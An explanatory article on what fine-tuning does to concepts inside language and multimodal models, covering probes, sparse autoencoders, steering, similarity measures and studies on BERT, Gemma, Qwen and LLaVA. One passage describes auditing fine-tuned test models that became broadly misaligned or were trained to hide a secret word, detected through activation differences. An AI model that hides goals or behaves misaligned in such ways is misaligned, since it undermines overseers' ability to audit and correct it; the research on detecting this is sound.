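# How fine-tuning changes the concepts inside language and multimodal models

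## Concepts inside a model, and four things fine-tuning can do to them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network on a narrower set of data. A developer might take a general language model and continue its training on medical questions, examples of polite refusal, or captioned photographs. Fine-tuning usually changes only the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), not the architecture. The *original model* is the network before fine-tuning, even if its developer had already trained it to follow instructions, and the *fine-tuned model* is the network afterward.

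Most people judge the effect of fine-tuning by testing the model's outputs. Suppose a model that could write French stops doing so after further training on English contracts. The training may have destroyed what the model had learned about French, or it may have left that knowledge intact and changed only the last steps of the computation, so that the model no longer produces French. The model would fail a French writing test in either case. But if the knowledge is still there, the model needs far less work to repair, and anyone who wanted the French permanently removed would be wrong to rely on the test.

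Catastrophic interference, or *catastrophic forgetting*, is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data, and it was observed in neural networks before language models existed. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round of the second training, the network no longer answered the first set properly. Performance fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Ratcliff (1990) found the same effect in network models of recognition memory, and adding hidden units did not help. The effect reflects a trade-off between plasticity and stability. The more easily a network's weights change, the better it can learn new material (plasticity), but the less it retains of the old (stability). French (1991) attributed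 the loss to overlap between the network's activations for old and new inputs. Testing that explanation requires tools for examining the inside of the network.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation* or hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds its result to a running sum called the residual stream, and researchers usually take their measurements from that sum. In a model that also takes images, an image encoder and a small connector network turn each image into a sequence of vectors, which the language model processes together with the text.

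A *concept* is a property of the input or of the planned output that the activations encode and that a person can name: the text is in French, the request is harmful, the picture shows a dog. The usual working assumption is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

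where $W_i$ is the direction of one concept and $x_i$ is the strength with which that concept is present. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". There is also an argument from the architecture. Layers consist mostly of linear functions, so a later layer can pick out a direction in one step.

The assumption often holds, though not always. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the strong claim that networks represent every concept as a direction from the weak claim that they represent some concepts this way. The strong claim has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week, but the weak claim is hard to refute. A concept may also seem to be missing because the researcher has defined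 it wrongly. In an experiment that the survey describes, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Classifiers for black stones against white reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

Models can also represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, if the directions overlap a little. This is *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy network with five concepts and two dimensions. When all the concepts were frequently present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as the directions of a pentagon. The price is interference, since one active concept looks like a faint trace of its neighbours.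 Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, measure that price with a capacity for each concept,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the concept's vector. A concept at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. In a regular pentagon each has 0.4, and the five together use up exactly the two dimensions available. Fine-tuning that turns or lengthens one vector therefore changes how cleanly later layers can read its neighbours, even if the new data never mention them.

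### Tools for reading and changing activations

The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(f)$, where the first term is the error of the rebuilt activation and $\Omega$ is a sparsity penalty that grows with the numbers in $f$. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that without the penalty, the encoder could memorise its input, because $f$ has more entries than $h$. Each entry of $f$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$,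 is a *feature*, which is a direction with a rule for when it is active. A person or another model then has to work out what the feature stands for.

The features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) don't always match concepts one to one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two common mismatches. An SAE may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may absorb part of a broader one. If a feature stops activating after fine-tuning, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the information.

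A *probe* is a simple classifier, typically $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, that learns from labelled examples to predict a concept from the activation $h$. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method by fitting such a classifier at every layer of a network. A linear probe measures only how well a flat boundary separates the two classes of activations. Because the researcher chooses the concept in advance, a probe can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for, a limit that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as inherent to the method.

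A probe can detect a concept accurately even if the model doesn't use it, so researchers have to intervene on the model to test for use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. The size of the change did not correlate with how accurately a probe could detect the property.

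*Steering* is an intervention that adds a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. One common way to get $v$, listed in *From Weights to Activations* (2026), is to subtract the mean activation over examples without the concept from the mean over examples with it. If the behaviour then changes as expected, the direction can influence the output. But the model may not ordinarily rely on it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which a successful edit worked through a route that was dormant until the researchers intervened.

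The opposite intervention, *ablation*, removes a direction or a component. For a direction $v$ of length one, the edited activation is $h - (v^\top h)\,v$. In one experiment from *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing random SAE features flipped 0.7%. A large effect is good evidence that the model uses what was removed, but a small one is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a simple example in which an activation stores the same yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$. Ablating the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe no longer works, but a newly fitted one reads $y$ from the second coordinate without loss.

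### Kinds of fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to predict each next token in example texts, as in its first training. Distillation is a variant in which a stronger model writes the examples. DeepSeek made its small reasoning models this way, from about 800,000 samples.

*Preference training* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Its most common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

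$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. It does not require the model to lose the ability to produce the rejected answer.

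In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model writes its own training texts, they tend to stay close to what it would have produced anyway.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in which weights they can change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (*LoRA*) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to about 131,000. The low rank limits the correction to each matrix but does not cap how far the activations move, because small corrections in many layers can add up.

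### Four questions, four outcomes

What has happened to a concept depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does the old probe, trained on the original model, still read the concept in the fine-tuned model?
2. Does a probe newly trained on the fine-tuned model read it?
3. Does the output depend on it, judging by steering and ablation?
4. If the behaviour has gone, does brief retraining restore it?

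In *refinement*, a concept becomes more specialised or more strongly used. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model can detect it, a probe trained on the original model usually can too, and the output depends on it at least as much as before. In *emergence*, a probe can detect a concept in the fine-tuned model that no probe could detect in the original. In *diminishment*, a newly trained probe can still detect the concept, but the output depends on it less, and brief retraining should restore the behaviour. In *representational forgetting*, even a newly trained probe cannot detect the concept. The output then cannot depend on the concept at that layer, and retraining has to build it again.

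The retraining question is the least precise of the four. We can call retraining "brief" only by comparing it with how long a similar model without the concept takes to learn it. Retraining also updates every layer, so a quick recovery may show that the concept had survived outside the layers the probe tested.

These are working definitions, and papers use the words differently. *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, sorts concepts into retained, seemingly deleted, recovered, decodable and lost. It calls a concept lost only if a linear map back to the old activations fails to revive it and a classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for it is exactly zero. A concept that the classifier predicts badly still counts as decodable. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025)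 distinguishes concepts that are refined from concepts that change completely by comparing the words that describe each concept before and after fine-tuning. The shares of "lost" concepts in different papers are therefore not comparable. The label can also depend on when a concept is measured, since the same concept can first diminish and later be forgotten. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviour changed long before the representation behind it did.

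### An example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, a layer has only two numbers per activation. In the original model, inputs with the concept produce the activation (3, 1) and inputs without it produce (1, 1), so the two differ only in the first number, by 2. The old probe classifies the concept as present if the first number is above 2. The rest of the model multiplies the first number by a readout weight of 1 and adds the result to its score for some output, so the concept raises that score by 2.

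| After fine-tuning | With concept | Without | Readout weight (first axis) | Effect on score | Old probe | New probe | Brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | (5, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | reads it | reads it | nothing to restore |
| Diminishment | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | reads it | reads it | raises the weight again |
| Rotation | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | fails | reads it | moves the readout to the second axis |
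| Loss | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | fails | fails | must rebuild the gap |

Emergence is the loss row run backwards: both kinds of input start at (1, 1), and training pulls them apart.

Rotation is the reason for asking about two probes. With the old probe alone, it looks exactly like loss. The output also looks like loss, because the readout still points along the first axis, but the full gap of 2 now lies along the second axis. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment and argue that realigning the readout recovers the performance, provided the concept has kept its full capacity. If the readout turns with the concept during fine-tuning, the behaviour does not suffer and only the old probe is out of date. A plain shift can also make the old probe misleading. If every input moves two steps along the first axis, to (5, 1) and (3, 1), the old probe classifies every input as having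 the concept, although the gap and its direction are unchanged.

Real rotations are usually partial. In the example, the old probe keeps working until the gap has turned by 60 degrees, when the inputs with the concept land on the probe's boundary. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to distilled and instruction-tuned versions of those models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set.

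That result holds for those model families, but not for all further training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map (a linear map plus a shift), fitted on pairs of old and new activations without any labels, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the activations still contained the information. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the drift. Under another training objective in the paper, freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, which no realignment can repair.

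## How far, and in what direction, the activations move overall

A probe tests for one concept at a time, but researchers often start by measuring how much a whole layer has changed. They give the same texts to the original and the fine-tuned model, record the activations, and reduce the difference to a single number. The result depends heavily on the measure they choose, because every measure fails to detect some kinds of change.

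### Four whole-layer measures

*Cosine similarity* compares the two models' activations for the same token, $h$ and $h'$:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h^\top h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two activation vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Large components dominate it. Suppose the first number in every activation is 10 and the second is +1 or −1, depending on whether a concept is present. If fine-tuning flips the sign of the second number for every token, the layer now encodes the concept backwards, but the cosine similarity between an activation before fine-tuning, (10, 1), and the same activation after, (10, −1), is still 0.98.

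*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, one row per input, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

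where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result does not change if one model's activations are rotated or uniformly stretched. It does change if some directions stretch more than others, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because the relative size of directions affects how networks learn.

Because CKA subtracts the column means, it stays at 1 if fine-tuning moves every activation by the same vector, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains. Moving the activations for only some inputs lowers CKA, even if a flat boundary still separates the classes perfectly, according to work by Davari and colleagues that *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes. A low score is also hard to interpret by itself, because linear CKA can approach zero for two networks that compute the same function, as *Contravariance Theory* proves.

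Researchers can also average *probe accuracy* over many concepts to measure a whole layer. If they train new linear probes, this average doesn't detect rotations or shifts of the activations, or changes in concepts without labels.

The *distance between weights* can be measured without any input text, but we can learn little from it about what the model computes. Kornblith and colleagues point out that multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, leaves the output exactly the same. Two models can therefore behave identically even though their weights are far apart.

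The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how differently cosine and CKA can score the same change. In that example, the original activations were (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it.

| Change | Cosine, inputs with the concept | Cosine, inputs without it | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.89 | 1 | undefined (nothing varies) |
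| Shift of every input | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1 |

Cosine similarity falls further for the rotation than for the loss, even though only the loss destroys information. Neither measure detects diminishment, because that change is in the weights applied to the activations.

### Early results from BERT

The first detailed studies of this kind used BERT, a 2018 language model that developers usually fine-tuned for one classification task at a time. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MNLI dataset), finding answers in a passage (SQuAD), and parsing grammar. They then trained new probes for eight linguistic properties, such as part of speech. Most probe scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points, about as much as they varied between repeated fine-tuning runs.

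Representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA, compares whole layers by correlating the two models' tables of similarities between tokens. By this measure, the changes were concentrated in the top layers. After MNLI training, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original on Wikipedia sentences, while training on grammar changed the model from about the fourth or fifth layer up. Activations moved much more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia.

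The direction of the movement was also systematic. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) grouped the activations by label and measured the distances between groups. Fine-tuning pushed the groups apart, even where a linear classifier could already separate them. In the higher layers, the distances between groups still had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances. But part-of-speech training, which gives all prepositions the same label, moved each of 40 preposition meanings closer to its nearest neighbour. The accuracy of a newly trained probe for those meanings fell from 87.75% to 83.24%.

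These results led to the view that fine-tuning changes a model's representations little. However, they come from a small model and classification tasks, and individual features can change a lot even when a layer's similarity score is high.

### Stable activations, changed features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for such changes in Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google with 26 layers and 1,152 numbers per activation. He fine-tuned all the weights in four copies of the model. He trained one copy on MultiNLI (the same inference task as MNLI), one on GSM8K (school arithmetic with worked steps) and one on WildJailbreak (refusals of harmful requests), using 2,000 examples for each. He trained the fourth on 50 examples of calls to software tools.

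Every 400 examples, Chopra compared the copy with the original at layers 7, 13 and 22. He computed the cosine between raw activations and also between lists of SAE features. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection trained on the original model, and he kept them frozen throughout. At the end of training the average cosines were as follows, for the largest dictionary, with 262,144 features:

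| Fine-tuning data | Layer 7, raw / SAE | Layer 13, raw / SAE | Layer 22, raw / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stability of the raw activations masks "significant underlying semantic drift". The contrast is real, but part of it follows from the two scales. If two vectors have the same length $r$ and a cosine of 0.96, then

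$$\|h - h'\| = r\sqrt{2(1 - 0.96)} \approx 0.28\,r$$

so the difference between them is 28% as long as the activation itself. In 1,152 dimensions, where two random vectors have a cosine near zero, 0.96 does indicate a close match. It still leaves room for a substantial change.

The SAE can then magnify that change. These dictionaries use an activation function called JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's value if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. If a feature's threshold is 1.0 and fine-tuning lowers its value from 1.05 to 0.99, a drop of under 6%, its output goes from 1.05 to 0. Splitting one concept across several similar features can add to the effect, since a slight change in the activation's direction may switch one of them off and another on. The SAE cosine would fall even though the concept was still there.

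One could measure how much of the fall in SAE cosine to 0.557 comes from this by adding to each original activation a perturbation that is as long as the fine-tuning shift but unrelated to it, then measuring the cosine again. Chopra's study has no such control, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning disturbs the features more than any other change of that size would.

The table contains some evidence that the SAE cosine measures more than the size of the shift. At layer 22, tool-calling data moved the raw activations slightly further than WildJailbreak did (0.976 against 0.980), but it changed the features much less (0.873 against 0.707), so the direction of the movement seems to matter. This comparison is weak, though, because Chopra tested each copy on text from its own task, and the tool-calling test set had only 13 examples, while the others had 100 each. The paper also gives two sets of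 values for its main result, the MultiNLI SAE cosines. They are 0.900, 0.847 and 0.509 in the introduction, but 0.874, 0.830 and 0.557 in the results table.

#### Which features changed

To find the main directions of change, Chopra subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, token by token, and removed the average difference. He then applied *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The leading direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variation at layer 7 but only 17 to 33% at layer 22, where the change was spread over more directions.

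Chopra then ran a feature-flip test. He took 500 activations from the original model, pushed each along one of these directions by one standard deviation of the change that fine-tuning had produced, and counted the SAE features that switched on or off. If a direction flipped unusually many features compared with the others, he marked it as an outlier and listed the ten features it flipped most often. A language model sorted those features into seven categories based on their published descriptions.

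Many of the listed features had no obvious link to the training data. After MultiNLI training, four of the ten listed at layer 22 (40%) concerned computer code, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts. But Chopra does not report how common code features are in the dictionary, or how often they flip under an arbitrary change to the activations, so the result may be due to chance.

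#### The claim about safety data

Chopra claims that safety training affects early layers more than other training does. For WildJailbreak, he counts 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. For MultiNLI the two counts are equal, and for GSM8K and tool calling the later layer has more.

These totals don't count all the features that flipped. The method lists ten features for each outlier direction, so 30 against 10 means three outlier directions against one. The three may be a product of the selection rule. Chopra kept only as many directions as he needed to cover 90% of the variation, and for WildJailbreak at layer 7 the first direction already covered 89.3%, so he could have kept as few as two or three. An outlier had to be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is impossible with only three values. When no direction qualifies, the method uses the five directions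 with the most flips, or all of them if there are fewer than five.

The cosines, however, give little reason to think that safety training works at an unusual depth. WildJailbreak changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other datasets did, and at layer 7 it changed the SAE features slightly less than MultiNLI or GSM8K did.

### Do the original model's dictionaries still fit?

If fine-tuning scrambled a model's features, an SAE trained on the original model should do badly on the fine-tuned one. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested this on three pairs of models, each made up of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model its developer made from it. They replaced the activations at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text.

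The chat version of Mistral-7B had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its original activations. Replacing them with reconstructions from an SAE trained on the chat model raised the loss to 1.78, and using an SAE trained on the base model raised it to 1.80. Deleting the activations raised it to 10.37. The base SAE fit less well in other respects, explaining 61% of the variance in the activations instead of 69% and needing more active features per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

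Chopra cites this work to support the view that SAEs become fragile after fine-tuning, although its main finding is that they usually transfer. Both studies can be right, because Kissane and colleagues tested whether the old dictionary can still describe the new activations, while Chopra tested whether the description uses the same features at the same strengths. A dictionary with far more entries than dimensions can describe a slightly moved activation almost as well with a different selection of entries.

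The exception was Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version's loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12 with the base SAE in place. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference in weights between the two versions, so in this case the distance between weights was informative. The failure does not mean that the chat model had lost the base model's concepts, just as the failure of an old probe would not.

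The researchers also had to leave out under 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that begins a text and some line breaks, because their activations are extremely long. The SAEs could not reconstruct these activations for the other model in a pair, and including them ruined the averages. Such tokens may also affect Chopra's SVD, since it weights each token by the squared length of its difference and he does not mention leaving any out. A few of them could make the change at layer 7 look more concentrated than it is.

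The misfit took little training to repair. Training the Mistral base SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model made it about as good as a new one trained on 800 million, with the extreme tokens included. However, Kissane and colleagues examined only one middle layer per model and did not check whether the repaired SAE's features were as easy to interpret.

### The average shift on unrelated text

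CKA ignores any shift that all activations share, and Chopra removed this shift before his SVD. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the shift alone can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when the test text is unrelated to the training data.

They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position $j$ they averaged the difference over all samples:

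$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Because the samples share no subject, averaging largely removes whatever is specific to one text and leaves the part of the change that occurs in every text.

The researchers used two existing methods to read this vector as words. The *logit lens* applies the model's own output layer to the vector, as if it were a final activation, and lists the tokens that score highest. *Patchscope* inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats tokens in a simple pattern, and records which tokens the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better: at the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of model. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced "Culinary".

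They also steered the fine-tuned model with $\bar\delta_j$ while it answered 20 unrelated requests, using the greatest strength that kept the text coherent. The answers came to resemble the fine-tuning data. One Qwen model had come to favor cats after training only on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. When the researchers steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

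Minder and colleagues tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful advice in one area, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a game, and one was the cat-loving model. The researchers asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained for. It identified the general purpose of 91% of the models when it had the token lists and steered answers and could ask each model five questions. Without the lists and steered answers, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions. It got most of the specifics right for 30% of the models with this material and 1% without it. Other language models graded GPT-5's answers, but the gap is far too large for grading noise to explain.

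#### Why the shift arises

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, whatever the text is about.

They tested this by undoing the shift. While the fine-tuned model ran, they replaced the part of each activation along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, so the model had been using the shift. On ordinary text, predictions improved for the Qwen and Llama models and got slightly worse for the Gemma model, but by no more than in the control condition.

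As a control of the kind Chopra's study lacks, the researchers repeated the replacement along other directions, each the difference between two randomly chosen activations of the original model. They preferred these to purely random directions because a model may barely use a random direction, so disturbing it would have little effect anyway. The control directions had effects close to zero in the Qwen and Llama models, and in all three models $\bar\delta$ had a much larger effect on the fine-tuning data than the controls did.

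If a uniform dataset causes the shift, varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in ordinary web text. One ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal numbers, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training, and with two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace disappeared with the smallest amount of ordinary text. The other two models' learning suffered much less.

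Broad fine-tuning leaves much less trace in the activations than narrow fine-tuning does. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training and a partial trace of training on a specialist domain. They warn that narrowly trained models, which many safety researchers use as test cases, may therefore be unrealistically easy to diagnose.

Because the average shift is taken over all inputs, it can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose fine-tuning moves the activations of inputs with a concept one step up and those of an equal number of inputs without it one step down. The gap between the two groups grows by two steps, which makes the concept easier to read from the activations, but the average shift is zero. Researchers can avoid this cancellation by averaging only over the inputs that belong to one concept, which gives the concept shift vector.

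## Matching concepts between the original and the fine-tuned model

To average the shift over one concept at a time, researchers need a list of concepts, which they usually find with an algorithm. If they run the algorithm on each model separately, the two lists have no common numbering. Concept 7 in the original model may correspond to concept 12 in the fine-tuned model, to two concepts, or to none. Researchers therefore have to decide what to compare a concept with before they can say that it has changed.

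Matching concepts requires a measure of similarity and a rule for forming pairs. The measure can compare the directions of two concepts, the words associated with them, or the inputs on which they are active. The simplest rule pairs each original concept with the most similar fine-tuned one, so several original concepts may share a partner and some fine-tuned concepts may have none. A one-to-one rule pairs concepts to maximize total similarity, which gives every concept a partner even if nothing in the other model's dictionary resembles it.

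### Twenty concepts for one word

Khayatan and colleagues used both rules on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. It combines the image encoder CLIP, a two-layer connector and the 7-billion-parameter language model Vicuna-1.5. The researchers fine-tuned the language model with LoRA on captions from Visual Genome, a collection of images with written descriptions. One copy learned from about 27,000 captions that mention places, another from 21,000 that mention colours, and a third from 5,000 that mention sentiments. They picked the captions by keyword, such as "beach", "turquoise" or "melancholy".

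To find the concepts, they chose a word such as "dog" and collected images whose captions contained it. They ran each image $m$ through both models and recorded the activation for that word at one layer, $a_m$ in the original model and $b_m$ in the fine-tuned one.

They then sorted each set into $K = 20$ groups with *K-means*. This algorithm starts with 20 centres, assigns every activation to one of them, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each final centre $u$ is a concept. When they did this for "dog" in a smaller model, two of the 20 concepts were about hot dogs.

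The centres are only vectors, so the researchers described each one in two ways. They looked at the images that activated it most, and they used the logit lens to get a list of its top-scoring words, $T(u)$. They paired each original concept $u_i^a$ with the fine-tuned concept that had the highest cosine similarity to it:

$$m(i) = \arg\max_j \cos(u_i^a, u_j^b)$$

The *text grounding overlap*, or T-Overlap, is the percentage of top words that two concepts share:

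$$\text{T-Overlap}(u, u') = 100 \times \frac{|T(u) \cap T(u')|}{|T(u)|}$$

For example, the paper's illustrations for the model tuned on places include the word lists "view, city, black, street" and "building, tall, city, street". These lists share two of their four words, so their T-Overlap is 50%. The lists "photograph, slice, plate, hand" and "plate, table, piece, restaurant" share only "plate", which gives 25%. The lists "beautiful, child, photograph, picture" and "red, shadow, sand, beach" share no words.

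With lists this short, one word changes the overlap score by 25 points. The score also depends on which words are included. In a similar illustration for "bus", Khayatan and colleagues left out words that appeared in many of the concepts, such as "bus" and "vehicle". Including them would raise the overlap between almost any two concepts. Because only the top-ranked words are compared, a word that drops just below the cut-off counts as lost even if its own score has barely changed.

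### Refined and completely changed concepts

T-Overlap varied widely, both among the 20 concepts of one model and between the three kinds of fine-tuning. Khayatan and colleagues call a concept refined if its overlap is relatively high and completely changed if it is relatively low, but they set no threshold between the two. Some refined concepts kept their subject and gained words for places, while some completely changed ones also had a new subject. After training on places, the words for some "bus" concepts included "district" and "crossing", which were not among the keywords used to pick the captions, so the model had not simply learned to favour those keywords.

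To follow the change over time, Khayatan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller, single-task model that they could fine-tune for longer. Cosine similarity and T-Overlap between the original concepts and their closest matches both fell as training went on. The two hot-dog concepts moved less than the concepts about actual dogs.

### Shifting the original concepts

The researchers also tested whether a simple addition could turn an original concept into its fine-tuned counterpart. For concept $k$, let $A_k$ be the images for which it is the most active concept in the original model. The *concept shift vector* is the average change in activation over those images, and adding it to the original concept gives a shifted concept $u_k^s$:

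$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(b_m - a_m), \qquad u_k^s = u_k^a + \alpha\,\Delta_k$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 1. For this test they used one-to-one matching, so that every fine-tuned concept had an original counterpart. They measured success as the relative gain in cosine similarity:

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\cos(u^b_{m(k)}, u_k^s) - \cos(u^b_{m(k)}, u_k^a)}{\cos(u^b_{m(k)}, u_k^a)}$$

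For five example concepts in the smaller model, the shift raised the cosine similarity to the fine-tuned match from 0.60–0.72 to 0.90–0.99. A rise from 0.63 to 0.98 corresponds to a recovery of 0.56. In LLaVA, the comparison used the concepts' top words for 14 caption words, from "dog" to "traffic light". Most shifted concepts had a higher average T-Overlap with their fine-tuned matches than the original concepts did, but the overlap was still incomplete, so the recovery was partial. The shift helped more at deeper layers, and using anywhere from 5 to 60 concepts made little difference.

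Khayatan and colleagues conclude that most fine-tuned concepts can be reconstructed from the original model. The algebra of K-means suggests a more modest reading. A K-means centre is the average of the activations in its group. If $A_k$ is that group and $\alpha = 1$, then

$$u_k^s = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} a_m + \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k}(b_m - a_m) = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} b_m$$

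The original activations cancel out, so the shifted concept is the average of the fine-tuned activations over the images of the original group. It will lie close to a fine-tuned concept if fine-tuning has kept those images together. This may be why $\alpha = 1$ worked best, or nearly best, in all three cases. But the result can't show that the fine-tuned concept was already present in the original model, because the shift vector comes from the fine-tuned model.

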